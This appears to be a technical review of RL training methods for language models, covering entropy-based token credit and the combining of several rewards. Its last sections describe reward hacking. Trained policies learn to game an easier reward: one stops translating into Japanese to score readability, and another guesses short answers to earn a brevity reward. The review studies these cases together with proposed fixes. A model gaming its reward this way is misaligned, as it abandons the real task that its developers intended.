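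For correct responses, HTPO treats hard prompts, where more than half of the responses fail, differently from easy ones. On hard prompts, it keeps reinforcing uncertain tokens beyond DAPO's upper limit, with $\rho$ held at that limit. If a token's $\rho$ has instead fallen below $1-\epsilon$, HTPO replaces $\rho$ with $1/\rho$, up to a cap. It also ignores the 0.6 percent of tokens with the lowest entropy. On easy prompts, it ignores the 2 percent with the highest entropy, to discourage needlessly long reasoning. In failed responses, HTPO treats low-entropy tokens as DAPO does.

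CreditFilter's case for penalising uncertain tokens is a derivation. Take a prefix with a chance of success $V_t$. A next token with credit $\delta_t$ changes that chance to $V_t+\delta_t$, so the average of credit times reward is the average of $\delta_t(V_t+\delta_t)$. Credit averages to zero, which leaves the average of $\delta_t^2$, the forking value $\nu_t$. The failed responses must offset this with $-\nu_t$, and they make up a share $1-V_t$ of the total. Zhao and colleagues therefore obtain

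$$\mathbb{E}[\delta_t\mid s_t,\ \text{failure}]=-\frac{\nu_t}{1-V_t}.$$

For the choice of method in the three-choice example, this gives the same −0.32 as before. A token where the policy had almost no alternative has almost no forking value and, unless failure was already very unlikely, almost no blame on average. Empirically, fork probability falls steadily along the entropy ranking of failed responses, and the fork consequence is roughly level over most of it, so the penalty should fall along the ranking too.

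#### Testing the arguments against each other

ACPO's observation about errors fits this derivation. The forking value is at most $V_t(1-V_t)$, so the average blame at a position is at most $V_t$. Suppose an error lowers the chance of success from 60 to 2 percent. Its credit is −0.58, while the average blame at any later position is at most 0.02, however uncertain the policy is there. An entropy-based penalty on the text after the error is therefore largely wasted.

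But the derivation doesn't support moving that penalty to confident tokens. After the error, their blame is also at most 0.02. Before the error, if the chance of success is 60 percent and the most likely token has a probability of 99.9 percent, the average blame at that position is at most 0.0025. The blame lies with choices that were uncertain while success was still possible, and entropy measures only the uncertainty.

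CreditFilter can't identify the error either. If entropy rises after the error, later tokens move to the top of the response's ranking and push down the token that caused the failure. The measurements suggest this weakens the ranking without reversing it. In failed responses from Qwen3-8B-Base, the average forking value was 0.00107 in the top 2.5 percent of positions, 0.00005 between 40 and 60 percent, and 0.00002 between 60 and 80 percent. The two lower figures are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

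At positions where the choice of token doesn't affect the chance of success, misplaced penalties cancel on average and only add noise, as they do under uniform credit. Rare slips, such as the miscopied digit, are the main exception to the reasoning behind CreditFilter.

#### *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*

Like GTPO and ACPO, Yeo and colleagues (September 2026) concentrate the penalty on confident tokens, but they argue from what happens when the policy tries again. They reason that failures tend to recur when the policy continues from a confident passage, while uncertain passages in failed responses still offer ways to recover, which a heavy penalty could suppress.

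They tested this on 20 moderately difficult mathematics problems per model, using two correct and two incorrect responses to each problem. As in their test with inserted cues, they sampled new continuations from the start of 32-token windows. This time they compared windows with high and low average entropy at similar relative positions in each response. The table shows how often the continuations were correct.

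| Model | Original response | From low-entropy windows | From high-entropy windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Correct | 57.8% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Incorrect | 7.0% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Correct | 62.5% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Incorrect | 3.2% | 15.9% |

The results for incorrect responses fit poorly with ACPO's account. Continuations from uncertain windows succeeded more often than those from confident ones, but the opposite would be expected if high entropy were mainly a symptom of an earlier error. Both patterns can occur, because a policy may become confused after some errors and settle confidently on a wrong answer after others.

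Under CreditFilter's accounting, the same figures support penalising uncertain tokens. In a failed response, the credits from any point to the end sum to minus the chance of success at that point. On average, that chance was about 0.16 at the start of the uncertain windows but only 0.03 to 0.07 at the start of the confident ones, so most of the loss had already happened by the time the policy was confidently heading for failure.

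The stronger argument from Yeo and colleagues is a proof that, in a single update to the logits, penalizing the sampled token never makes the distribution over the other tokens more even, and a stronger penalty can make it more concentrated. Suppose the sampled token has a probability of 0.4 and the two alternatives have 0.4 and 0.2. One update of unit strength raises the alternatives' logits by 0.4 and 0.2, which increases the ratio of their probabilities from 2 to 2.44. At half the strength, the ratio rises only to 2.21. When the sampled token is nearly certain, the alternatives' probabilities are so small that the update barely changes their ratio.

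A lighter penalty on uncertain tokens can therefore help preserve exploration, even if those tokens carry most of the blame. CreditFilter's derivation covers only how to estimate credit, so it can't show how much exploration is worth. Training tests haven't shown this yet either. He and colleagues got better results from penalising only uncertain tokens than from penalising only confident ones, while Yeo and colleagues found the opposite when they varied the penalty within their own method.

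## Whether entropy weighting improves training

Most researchers who propose entropy weights report higher scores on mathematics tests when the only reward is for a correct answer. The gains vary widely between studies, and the evidence that better credit assignment causes them is weaker than the evidence for the gains themselves.

### Tests of the 20 percent mask

In the best-known result, from 2025, Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models using DAPO, with and without their mask, which limits updates to the 20 percent of tokens with the highest entropy. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the mask made little difference at 8 billion parameters (54.2 compared with 53.7), but it raised the score from 61.4 to 64.4 at 14 billion and from 66.6 to 70.7 at 32 billion. They concluded that larger models benefit more.

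For the 8-billion-parameter model, keeping 10, 20 or 50 percent of tokens gave similar scores, while training only on the least uncertain 80 percent gave much lower scores. Llama-3.1-8B also scored higher with the mask, but Wang and colleagues consider this result less convincing because the model did poorly on AIME with or without it.

Two other groups have since compared the mask with DAPO. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so a model that always solves one problem it used to fail gains 3.3 points.

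| Study | Model | AIME 2024, DAPO | AIME 2024, mask | Change | Change on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 33.3 | 34.6 | +1.3 | +0.8 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | 45.2 | 50.4 | +5.2 | +4.8 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-32B-Base | 55.8 | 63.5 | +7.7 | +11.0 |
| Tan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2 | 30.8 | +9.6 | +1.9 |
| Tan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | 34.1 | 34.7 | +0.6 | +1.5 |
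| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 24.4 | 30.2 | +5.8 | +5.9 |

The mask helped in every row, but the earlier link between its benefit and model size did not recur. Tan and colleagues found a large gain on AIME 2024 for the small model and almost none for the large one. They limited responses to 4,096 tokens, whereas the 32-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues trained with the mask averaged about 12,000 tokens on AIME. The limit may have removed any benefit that depends on long reasoning.

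The baselines also differ. Zhao and colleagues used the same model and training problems as Wang and colleagues, but their DAPO baseline scored 9 points lower on AIME 2024, which is more than most of the gains in the table. Wang and colleagues used batches four times as large and reported their best checkpoint, while Zhao and colleagues averaged three late checkpoints.

### Ranking within each response

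For the comparison in the table, Zhao and colleagues used the training script that Wang and colleagues released. They also applied the mask's rule in their own DAPO set-up, changing only which tokens it ranked together.

| Tokens kept | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (DAPO) | 83.0 | 24.4 | 17.7 |
| Top 20 percent of the batch | 74.1 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Top 20 percent of each response | 82.5 | 32.2 | 26.3 |

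The rule scored below DAPO on all three tests with a batch-wide ranking. When the ranking was done within each response instead, the rule scored well above DAPO on AIME and about the same on MATH500, a set of 500 mostly easier problems. These results support Zhao and colleagues' objection to batch-wide ranking.

However, the released script also ranks tokens across responses, and it beat DAPO on AIME, so ranking across responses isn't always harmful. The script differs from the other version in several ways, including a new threshold at every update and a different weight decay, and single runs can't show which difference mattered.

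Zhao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B-Base with CreditFilter, their full method with gradually declining weights, and compared it with DAPO. They ran each method three times for 400 steps, with the training prompts in a different order each time.

| Test | DAPO, mean | CreditFilter, mean | Mean gain | Gain in each pair of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 78.3 | 86.0 | +7.7 | +4.6, −2.7, +21.2 |
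| AIME 2024 | 22.1 | 32.6 | +10.5 | +9.4, +2.3, +19.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7 | 25.8 | +9.1 | +10.0, +2.6, +14.8 |

The third pair inflates the averages because DAPO did unusually badly in it, scoring 66.0 on MATH500 compared with 83.0 and 85.8 in the other two. With only three pairs, a 95 percent confidence interval for the gain on AIME 2024 runs from about −11 to +32 points.

The direction of the AIME result is more certain than its size. On both AIME tests, CreditFilter's worst run beat DAPO's best. Zhao and colleagues also tested a variant that kept the top 20 percent of each response instead of using declining weights, and all three of its runs beat every DAPO run on both tests. If the choice of method made no difference, the three DAPO runs would have a 1 in 84 chance of ranking last among the nine runs on a given test.

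These gains are over a weak baseline, though. CreditFilter's averages of 32.6 and 25.8 on the two AIME tests are close to the 33.3 and 25.4 that Wang and colleagues reported for plain DAPO on the same model, although the two groups evaluated their models differently, so the comparison is only approximate. CreditFilter may partly be making up for a set-up in which DAPO performs poorly, so its benefit over a well-tuned DAPO run could be smaller.

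### What the controls show

Zhao and colleagues changed one part of CreditFilter at a time, using the first prompt order.

| Version | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 83.0 | 24.4 | 17.7 |
| CreditFilter | 87.6 | 33.8 | 27.7 |
| Random ranks within each response | 84.9 | 25.5 | 21.7 |
| Reversed ranks within each response | 69.4 | 17.6 | 11.9 |
| Ranks across the batch | 82.6 | 26.4 | 19.4 |
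| Weights that decline half as fast | 72.2 | 21.8 | 19.0 |
| Full credit on easy prompts | 79.2 | 30.4 | 22.8 |
| Reduced credit on easy prompts, equal token weights | 71.3 | 16.8 | 13.8 |

The random-rank version used the same weights as CreditFilter but shuffled them among the tokens of each response, to test whether unequal weights help regardless of which tokens receive them. It scored only 1 to 4 points above DAPO, so most of CreditFilter's gain in this comparison depended on the entropy order.

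Reversing the ranks gave the largest weights to the most confident tokens. Scores fell far below DAPO's, and the policy's average entropy dropped to 0.01 nats, so it rarely sampled alternative tokens. This is consistent with the idea that credit should not be concentrated on confident tokens. But DAPO's worst run had similar scores (66.0, 16.3 and 13.1), so other causes can also produce scores this low.

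Ranking across the batch removed most of the gain, as it did with the mask's rule. The last two rows show the separate effects of the token weights and of CreditFilter's reduction of credit for correct responses to easy prompts. The reduction alone lowered every score. The token weights without the reduction raised the AIME scores by 5 to 6 points but lowered MATH500 by 4 and left 11 to 16 percent of responses unfinished at the length limit.

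Each control was run only once, so smaller differences could be due to chance. On AIME 2024, CreditFilter beat the random ranks by 8.3 points, but its three runs differed by as much as 8.2 points.

Credit alone does not easily explain the result for the version with slower-declining weights. Its weights matched the measured forking values about as well as keeping the top 20 percent of each response did (0.57 for correct responses and 0.48 for incorrect ones, compared with 0.40 and 0.51), but it scored 21.8 on AIME 2024, while keeping the top 20 percent scored 38.0. Either results vary greatly between runs, or something besides the match with forking values affects them.

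### GTPO and ERPO

Tan and colleagues tested GTPO, which adds an entropy term to each token's reward, on two Qwen2.5 models. With the 7-billion-parameter model, GTPO scored 34.2 on AIME 2024, compared with 28.4 for GRPO, 21.2 for DAPO and 30.8 for the 20 percent mask. With the 32-billion-parameter model, it led DAPO by only 1.2 points on AIME 2024 but by 5.2 on AIME 2025. Tan and colleagues report no repeat runs or error bars. GTPO also used its own length penalty, which depends on prompt difficulty and isn't part of standard DAPO.

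GRPO-S, a variant in the same paper, adjusts each response's reward according to its average entropy, then gives every token in the response the same advantage. With GRPO-S, the smaller model scored 34.7 on AIME 2024 and the larger one 35.5, slightly above their scores of 34.2 and 35.2 with GTPO. Favouring uncertain correct responses over confident ones was therefore enough to match GTPO's improvement over DAPO, without separate credit for each token.

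Yu and colleagues compared ERPO with GRPO on Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was higher with ERPO than with GRPO at every size: 9.7 versus 8.2 percent with 1.5 billion parameters, 13.7 versus 13.0 percent with 3 billion, and 22.2 versus 20.5 percent with 7 billion. Only the 3-billion-parameter comparison has three runs of each method, and its gain of 0.62 points is the smallest. That gain is about three times its standard error, but three runs give only a rough estimate of the error.

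Without entropy weighting, ERPO applies its correction at full strength at every position. This version reached 12.6 percent accuracy in a test, compared with 13.7 for full ERPO and 12.7 for GRPO, so the whole gain disappeared. This is good evidence that entropy matters to ERPO, but the test used a single random seed. ERPO's lead over GRPO was 1.0 point with that seed and averaged only 0.4 with the other two.

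### Alternatives to entropy

In a second paper, *Beyond Entropy*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that entropy can't separate useful exploration from confusion, because a policy can be uncertain in either case. Their method, contrastive policy optimization (CPO), compares the probability of each sampled token before and after the model is given a reference answer. CPO raises the advantage of tokens that the answer makes more probable and lowers the advantage of those it makes less probable. A cap stops this adjustment from reversing the sign of the response's advantage. When all the responses to a prompt earn the same reward, CPO uses the adjustment alone, so it can learn from prompts that give GRPO no learning signal.

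This signal was tested on responses to 500 mathematics problems. In each response, 16 continuations were sampled from just after the first token whose probability changed by more than a chosen factor. Where the reference answer cut the token's probability to less than a tenth of its original value, about 48 percent of continuations were correct, compared with 57 percent where the probability did not change. Tokens that became more probable did not lead to higher accuracy. The signal is therefore better at finding harmful tokens than helpful ones.

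Xu and colleagues measured Pass@16, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 16 attempts, and averaged it over seven benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-4B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.5 | 68.5 |
| DAPO | 63.8 | 71.6 |
| 20 percent mask | 60.3 | 70.0 |
| Four other methods that use entropy | 59.5 to 63.9 | 66.4 to 70.4 |
| CPO | 70.2 | 77.0 |

This is the strongest evidence here against entropy weighting, since the mask scored below DAPO overall with both models. However, three of the seven benchmarks test general knowledge and logic. On the four mathematics benchmarks, the mask averaged higher than DAPO with Qwen3-4B-Base (70.0 versus 64.9) but lower with Qwen2.5-Math-7B (60.6 versus 63.7). CPO averaged the highest of the three with both models, at 72.7 and 71.2 respectively, though much of its lead with the smaller model came from subjects other than mathematics.

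CPO also has more information in this comparison, because it uses the reference answer to evaluate individual tokens while the entropy methods use only the final reward. Of the 100 tokens that each measure ranked highest, 76 percent were the same, so CPO's advantage may come less from finding different tokens than from determining whether to encourage them.

The other *Beyond Entropy*, by Feng and colleagues, selects tokens by Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of entropy. Across Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, it reports that Pass@4 improved by an average of 4.4 percent over GRPO and 5.0 percent over the 20 percent mask, which implies that the mask did slightly worse than GRPO. Its signal doesn't use correctness either. If the gain holds up, it shows that a signal can improve on entropy without a reference answer, but not that a better signal must detect errors.

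### Longer responses and more training

Entropy weighting often makes responses longer, which could raise scores by letting the model reason at greater length. In the 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, the mask increased average response length by 37 percent for the smallest model, 61 percent for the middle-sized one and 24 percent for the largest. The smallest model's score barely changed, so longer responses were not enough to improve accuracy.

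Zhao and colleagues studied response length in the most detail. Their CreditFilter model wrote 2.8 to 4.3 times as much text as the DAPO model before first stating its final answer. When they cut every response at about 4,000 tokens, CreditFilter scored 16.8 on AIME 2024 and DAPO scored 24.2. At about 8,000 tokens, CreditFilter led 28.6 to 24.3. Its advantage therefore depends on a token limit that allows long reasoning.

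Sampling more DAPO responses didn't close the gap. Taking the most common answer from three DAPO responses used more tokens than one CreditFilter response but scored only 26.4 on AIME 2024. Even with eight responses, DAPO reached 30.3, compared with 33.8 for a single CreditFilter response. CreditFilter apparently taught the model to use long responses productively.

Longer responses also mean more training text: over 400 steps, CreditFilter trained on 6.0 billion tokens and DAPO on 2.9 billion, and CreditFilter took about twice as long on the same hardware. Zhao and colleagues therefore continued the DAPO run and compared the two methods at about 4.2 billion training tokens. CreditFilter still led by 2.1 points on MATH500, 4.3 on AIME 2024 and 4.6 on AIME 2025, roughly half its lead at equal steps. DAPO gained almost nothing from the extra training, so the amount of training text alone can't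 explain the difference.

In the three-seed comparison by Yu and colleagues, ERPO's training responses were 8 percent shorter than GRPO's, but its accuracy was slightly higher. Accuracy can therefore improve without longer responses, although ERPO's gain was much smaller than CreditFilter's.

Nearly all these tests used Qwen models and mathematics problems. Uncertainty in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is spread over many more positions than in Qwen models, so CreditFilter weights fitted to a Qwen model could discard useful tokens in a Llama model.

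### Better credit or better exploration

Entropy weights may also help by sustaining exploration, even if they assign credit poorly. Wang and colleagues favour this explanation for their results. In their runs, keeping 20 percent of tokens maintained a higher average entropy than keeping 10, 50 or 100 percent. Tan and colleagues saw entropy recover during training with GTPO and GRPO-S but continue to fall with DAPO. GRPO-S gives all tokens in a response the same credit, so exploration is a natural explanation for its gains.

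More entropy isn't always better. In the runs by Zhao and colleagues, GRPO's entropy collapsed, while DAPO's rose above 3 nats after step 263 and stayed there. CreditFilter's entropy mostly stayed between the two. In earlier pilot runs, policies that spent long periods above 3 nats ended with lower accuracy, so part of CreditFilter's gain may come from avoiding such periods.

CreditFilter's return to uniform credit at high entropy is meant to prevent such problems, but it can't account for the whole gain. Without this step, the method still beat DAPO by 8.3 points on AIME 2024 and 5.6 on AIME 2025. The token weights could still affect exploration, because they too can change entropy.

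Zhao and colleagues also measured where the weights change the policy. Starting from three checkpoints of a CreditFilter run, they trained for five more steps with either CreditFilter's weights or uniform ones. CreditFilter's weights changed the policy's token probabilities 1.4 to 2.3 times as much, although the parameters moved no further. But the extra change wasn't concentrated at high-entropy tokens. The top 20 percent of tokens by entropy accounted for 24 to 36 percent of the total change with CreditFilter's weights and 29 to 37 percent with uniform ones.

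All positions share the same parameters, so an update based on a few tokens can change the policy at every position. These changes could still be better because they come from more informative tokens. But the experiment doesn't show that CreditFilter mainly improves the policy's choices at decision points, which is the most direct prediction of the argument from credit.

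## What happens when several rewards are added together

Nearly all the training results so far come from runs that rewarded only correct answers. If developers also reward style, the algorithm has to combine two scores into one advantage for each response before it applies token weights. Token weights can't reverse an advantage's sign, so they can't fix a combination that rewards a wrong answer.

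Suppose a policy writes four responses to a prompt. One verifier scores each response 0 or 1 for task success, and another scores it 0 or 1 for style. Response A is correct but plain, B and C are wrong but stylish, and D is wrong and plain. The table shows their advantages when GRPO uses the sum of the two scores and when GDPO normalizes each score separately before adding them.

| Response | Task | Style | GRPO on the sum | GDPO, task part | GDPO, style part | GDPO, total |
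|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | +0.50 | +1.50 | −0.87 | +0.63 |
| B | 0 | 1 | +0.50 | −0.50 | +0.87 | +0.37 |
| C | 0 | 1 | +0.50 | −0.50 | +0.87 | +0.37 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −0.50 | −0.87 | −1.37 |

A, B and C each have a total reward of 1, so GRPO reinforces a wrong stylish answer as strongly as a correct plain one. Two of the four responses are wrong and stylish, so that kind of answer gets twice as much reinforcement overall as the correct plain kind. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to caption images, proves that in general GRPO reinforces responses to the same prompt equally if they have the same weighted total, whatever their separate scores.

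### Reward collapse and GDPO

Liu and colleagues, who developed GDPO at Nvidia, describe this as a collapse of different reward combinations into identical advantages. It also happens between prompts. Suppose GRPO compares two responses, and one satisfies one reward component while the other satisfies none. Their advantages are +0.71 and −0.71. If the better response satisfies both components, the advantages are the same, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap.

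Omitting that division would separate these two cases, but A, B and C would still tie. When the researchers omitted it while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call tools, the model never learned the required output format.

GDPO instead applies GRPO's formula to each component and then adds the results. If $R_{i,k}$ is the score of response $i$ on component $k$, and $w_k$ is that component's weight, then

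$$A_{i,k}=\frac{R_{i,k}-\mathrm{mean}(R_{1,k},\dots,R_{G,k})}{\mathrm{std}(R_{1,k},\dots,R_{G,k})},\qquad A_i=\sum_k w_k A_{i,k}.$$

Finally, GDPO subtracts the mean of $A_i$ over the whole batch and divides by its standard deviation, so that adding components doesn't make the updates larger. Each group's advantages already average zero, so this step only rescales them, without changing their order or signs. Zhai and colleagues point out that every token in a response still gets the same advantage.

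With equal weights, GDPO puts A ahead of B and C because the task scores have a smaller standard deviation than the style scores, not because task success matters more. Going from 0 to 1 on a component raises a response's advantage by one divided by that component's standard deviation. That increase is 2.00 for the task and 1.73 for style, so A leads by 0.27. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no score is largest when half the responses satisfy it, so GDPO gives more weight to the component whose success rate is further from one half. If two responses had been correct and plain and only one wrong and stylish, the wrong one would have received +0.63 and the correct ones +0.37 each. In the original example, B and C still have positive advantages, which add up to more than A's.

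### How GDPO performs in training

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on three tasks. The first was tool calling, with one reward for the correct call and one for its format. Averaged over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 32.8 percent accuracy with GDPO, compared with 30.2 percent with GRPO, and its rate of correct formatting was 80.7 percent, compared with 76.3. For a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO improved accuracy by 1.7 percentage points and correct formatting by 0.6.

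The second task was mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for using at most 4,000 tokens. With DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, both GRPO and GDPO reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered, more strongly with GDPO. After about 400 steps, correctness began to fall again with GRPO and its longest responses grew sharply, while GDPO kept improving on both measures. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to inaccurate advantages, which is plausible but doesn't explain its timing, because the inaccuracies are present from the first step.

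The next table shows accuracy on AIME, with the share of responses over the length limit in brackets.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

GDPO beat GRPO with all three models, but even GDPO left them less accurate than before training. Their answers had become shorter, but accuracy was the harder goal. On the other four mathematics benchmarks, the two methods scored within a point of each other for the two larger models.

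The third task was programming. With rewards for passing tests and for length, GDPO's test pass rate was 1.1 to 3.3 points higher than GRPO's. With an added third reward for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were almost equal, but GDPO produced fewer overlong responses and fewer bugs.

Other groups have found less consistent gains from GDPO. Liu, Liu and colleagues (*GD²PO*, 2026) trained three models to call tools and averaged the results over five runs. With three reward components, GDPO's call accuracy was 7.6, 0.1 and 3.8 points higher than GRPO's. With two components, the differences were −0.6, +0.3 and −1.6 points. In programming tests by Hu, Jing and colleagues (*CorrGRPO*, 2026), GDPO's average pass rate was 1.6 points higher than GRPO's for one model and within 0.2 points of it for the other three.

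### When the components cancel

GDPO can also leave responses tied. Suppose C had been both correct and stylish, so that the four responses scored (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) and (0,0). Half of them satisfy each component, so the two standard deviations are equal. A, the correct plain answer, then gets +0.87 for the task and −0.87 for style. B, the wrong stylish one, gets the reverse, so both totals are zero.

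The tie extends to the whole group when every response satisfies exactly one of two components. Liu and colleagues give an example in the GDPO paper, where three responses score 1, 1, 0 on one component and 0, 0, 1 on the other. They present it as a difference that GDPO preserves. Each response's two separate advantages are non-zero, but they are exact opposites, so with equal weights they sum to zero.

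GD²PO is meant to solve this problem by discarding responses whose reward components conflict. Its strict version drops any response with a positive advantage on one component and a negative advantage on another. A milder version divides the absolute value of the total advantage by the sum of the absolute values of its components, and drops the response if the ratio is below a threshold, such as 0.5 or 0.8. Both versions also reduce the update for prompts that lose many responses.

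In the original example, the ratio is 0.27 for A, B and C, and 1 for D, so GD²PO would stop reinforcing the two stylish but wrong answers. But it would also discard the only correct answer and learn only from D's failure. In the two-component tool-calling test, the strict version scored 1.3 to 1.7 points higher on correct calls than the better of GRPO and GDPO, which is less than the standard deviation between the strict version's own runs.

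### Mixing policies instead of rewards

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* that rewards should not be combined before the update. When they are, conflicting rewards push the same parameters in different directions, and the result is a compromise that does poorly on each reward.

Their method, PRISM, trains a separate "positive" policy for each component, plus one "negative" policy that learns to produce responses that fail on any component. All of them use the same language model, and a short learned prefix selects which policy it follows. To write each token, PRISM combines their logits:

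$$z=\sum_k \alpha_k z_k^{+}-\gamma z^{-},\qquad \sum_k \alpha_k-\gamma=1.$$

Here $z_k^{+}$ are the logits of the positive policy for component $k$ and $z^{-}$ are those of the negative policy. Subtracting $z^{-}$ makes the tokens that lead to failures less probable. Developers can change the weights $\alpha_k$ without retraining the model, for example to favour accuracy over style. However, each token takes one pass through the model per policy, though the passes can run in parallel.

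In the four-response example, the task policy would learn from A without any penalty for A's plain style. But the style policy would learn from B and C, including their mistakes, and bring those mistakes into the mixture. The positive policies also update the same underlying model, so they can still interfere with one another.

Liang and colleagues tested PRISM on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with rewards for accuracy and format. With PRISM, 28.4 percent of DeepSeek-R1-1.5B's answers were both correct and properly formatted, compared with 8.7 percent with GDPO. For two Qwen2.5 models, the shares were 25.7 percent compared with 21.4 percent, and 28.6 percent compared with 26.8 percent. Most of DeepSeek's gain came from formatting. Its rate of correct formatting rose from 26 to 81 percent, while its accuracy rose only from 28 to 33 percent.

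### Components with different scales

The examples so far score every component from 0 to 1. If one component's score varies much more than another's, it dominates the sum. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that when components are uncorrelated, each component's correlation with GRPO's advantage equals its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. For two components with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first component has little effect on the update.

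MO-GRPO normalises each component separately, using the formula that GDPO later used but without the final batch step. Both correlations then become 0.71. Ichihara and colleagues tested it on translation into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability, an aspect of style. Readability scores varied more than accuracy scores. With GRPO, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its outputs was a simple English sentence, which scored 0.99 out of 1 for readability.

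Over the whole test set, a language model judge preferred the GRPO model's translations to the original model's in 35.6 percent of cases, compared with 68.8 percent for the MO-GRPO model's.

CorrGRPO addresses a different effect of scale. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total reward, whose square is the sum of the covariances between all pairs of components, including each component with itself. In an example from Hu and colleagues, one of three components accounts for 91 percent of that sum simply because its scores cover a wider range. CorrGRPO replaces the covariances with correlations $\rho_{kl}$, which don't depend on scale:

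$$A_i=\frac{\sum_k\big(R_{i,k}-\mathrm{mean}(R_{1,k},\dots,R_{G,k})\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_{k,l}\rho_{kl}}}.$$

CorrGRPO has the same numerator as GRPO, so it multiplies all of GRPO's advantages in a group by the same positive number. A, B and C each get +0.27 and remain tied. A component with a large scale still dominates the comparison between responses.

GRPO and CorrGRPO differ in how much each prompt contributes to the update. Suppose four programs written for the same prompt all fail their tests, but two of them earn 0.05 points for correct format. GRPO magnifies this difference into advantages of +0.87 and −0.87, while CorrGRPO leaves the advantages at +0.025 and −0.025. Cursor stopped dividing by the standard deviation to avoid the same kind of magnification.

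This may explain part of CorrGRPO's success in programming, where Hu and colleagues used seven reward components with weights from 0.05 for format to 0.60 for passing every test. Averaged over four benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 51.5 percent of problems when trained with CorrGRPO, 48.9 percent with GDPO and 47.3 percent with GRPO. For three smaller models, CorrGRPO beat GRPO by 0.8 to 2.3 points.

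### Components learned at different speeds

Separate normalisation creates its own problem once the policy has mastered a component. Nearly all responses then get the same score on that component, and the remaining differences are mostly noise. GDPO still scales these differences up to the same scale as real differences in the other components. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which fluctuations of 0.05 become advantages of 1.41, while a real success on another component gets 1.73.

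Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting (SAW) recalculates the weight of each reward component at every step. Each weight is proportional to the component's *coefficient of variation*, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean over the batch. When most responses do well on a component, its mean is high and its spread is low, so its weight falls.

If the four example responses were the whole batch, the coefficients of variation would be 2.00 for the task and 1.15 for style. Combined with GDPO, SAW would turn these into weights of 1.27 and 0.73. A would get +1.27, D would get −1.27, and B and C would get exactly zero. This is because multiplying a component's advantage by its coefficient of variation gives the score divided by the component's mean score, minus one. Success on a component therefore counts for more when it is rarer.

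This helps when the task is harder than the style, but SAW has no information about which component matters more. In the tool-calling test by He and colleagues, the model mastered correctness after 25 to 30 steps and format much later, so SAW shifted weight from correctness to format. Developers can multiply SAW's weights by fixed weights that reflect their priorities.

The measured gains are small. In tool calling, SAW improved accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 points, depending on the model and on whether the researchers combined it with GRPO or GDPO. They also trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, using a language model to award up to 10 points each for quality and conciseness. SAW raised the total score from 18.20 to 18.80 with GRPO and from 18.80 to 19.07 with GDPO. It added less than 3 percent to the training time.

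### Rewarding style only when the task succeeds

None of these methods requires task success before giving credit for style. Giving style a smaller weight instead often fails when style is much easier than the task. In the GDPO study, lowering the length reward's weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

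*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo et al., 2026) explains why giving a reward a small weight may not limit its influence in GRPO. Suppose none of four responses to a hard prompt is correct, two are stylish, and style is worth only 0.1. The total rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, and after GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are +0.87 for the stylish responses and −0.87 for the others. They would be the same if style were worth 1, so the weight has no effect on prompts that the policy can't yet solve.

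In a simplified model with two yes-or-no rewards, a policy trained with GRPO provably ends up choosing the easier reward, even if it initially prefers the harder one. The proof covers any rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit to a response that earns only one of them. Under such a rule, a kind of response that always earns the easy reward earns more on average than one that only sometimes earns the hard reward.

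Their experiments produced the same failure. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics and added a reward for responses shorter than 200 tokens. The table shows the share of problems that the model solved at least once in four attempts.

| Reward | Problems solved | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Correctness plus brevity | 22.0% | 9 |
| The same, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 21.3% | 9 |
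| The same, normalised separately (MO-GRPO) | 21.7% | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if the answer is correct | 58.1% | 175 |

With the first three combinations, the model stopped reasoning and guessed an answer. The last row is the researchers' method, which multiplies the style reward by the correctness reward, so a wrong answer gets no reward for being short. In the four-response example, this gives A an advantage of +1.50 and the other three −0.50 each.

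Liu and colleagues tested the same condition with GDPO. DeepSeek-R1-7B's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, above the 55.4 percent it scored before training, but the share of overlong responses also rose, from 0.2 to 12.3 percent.

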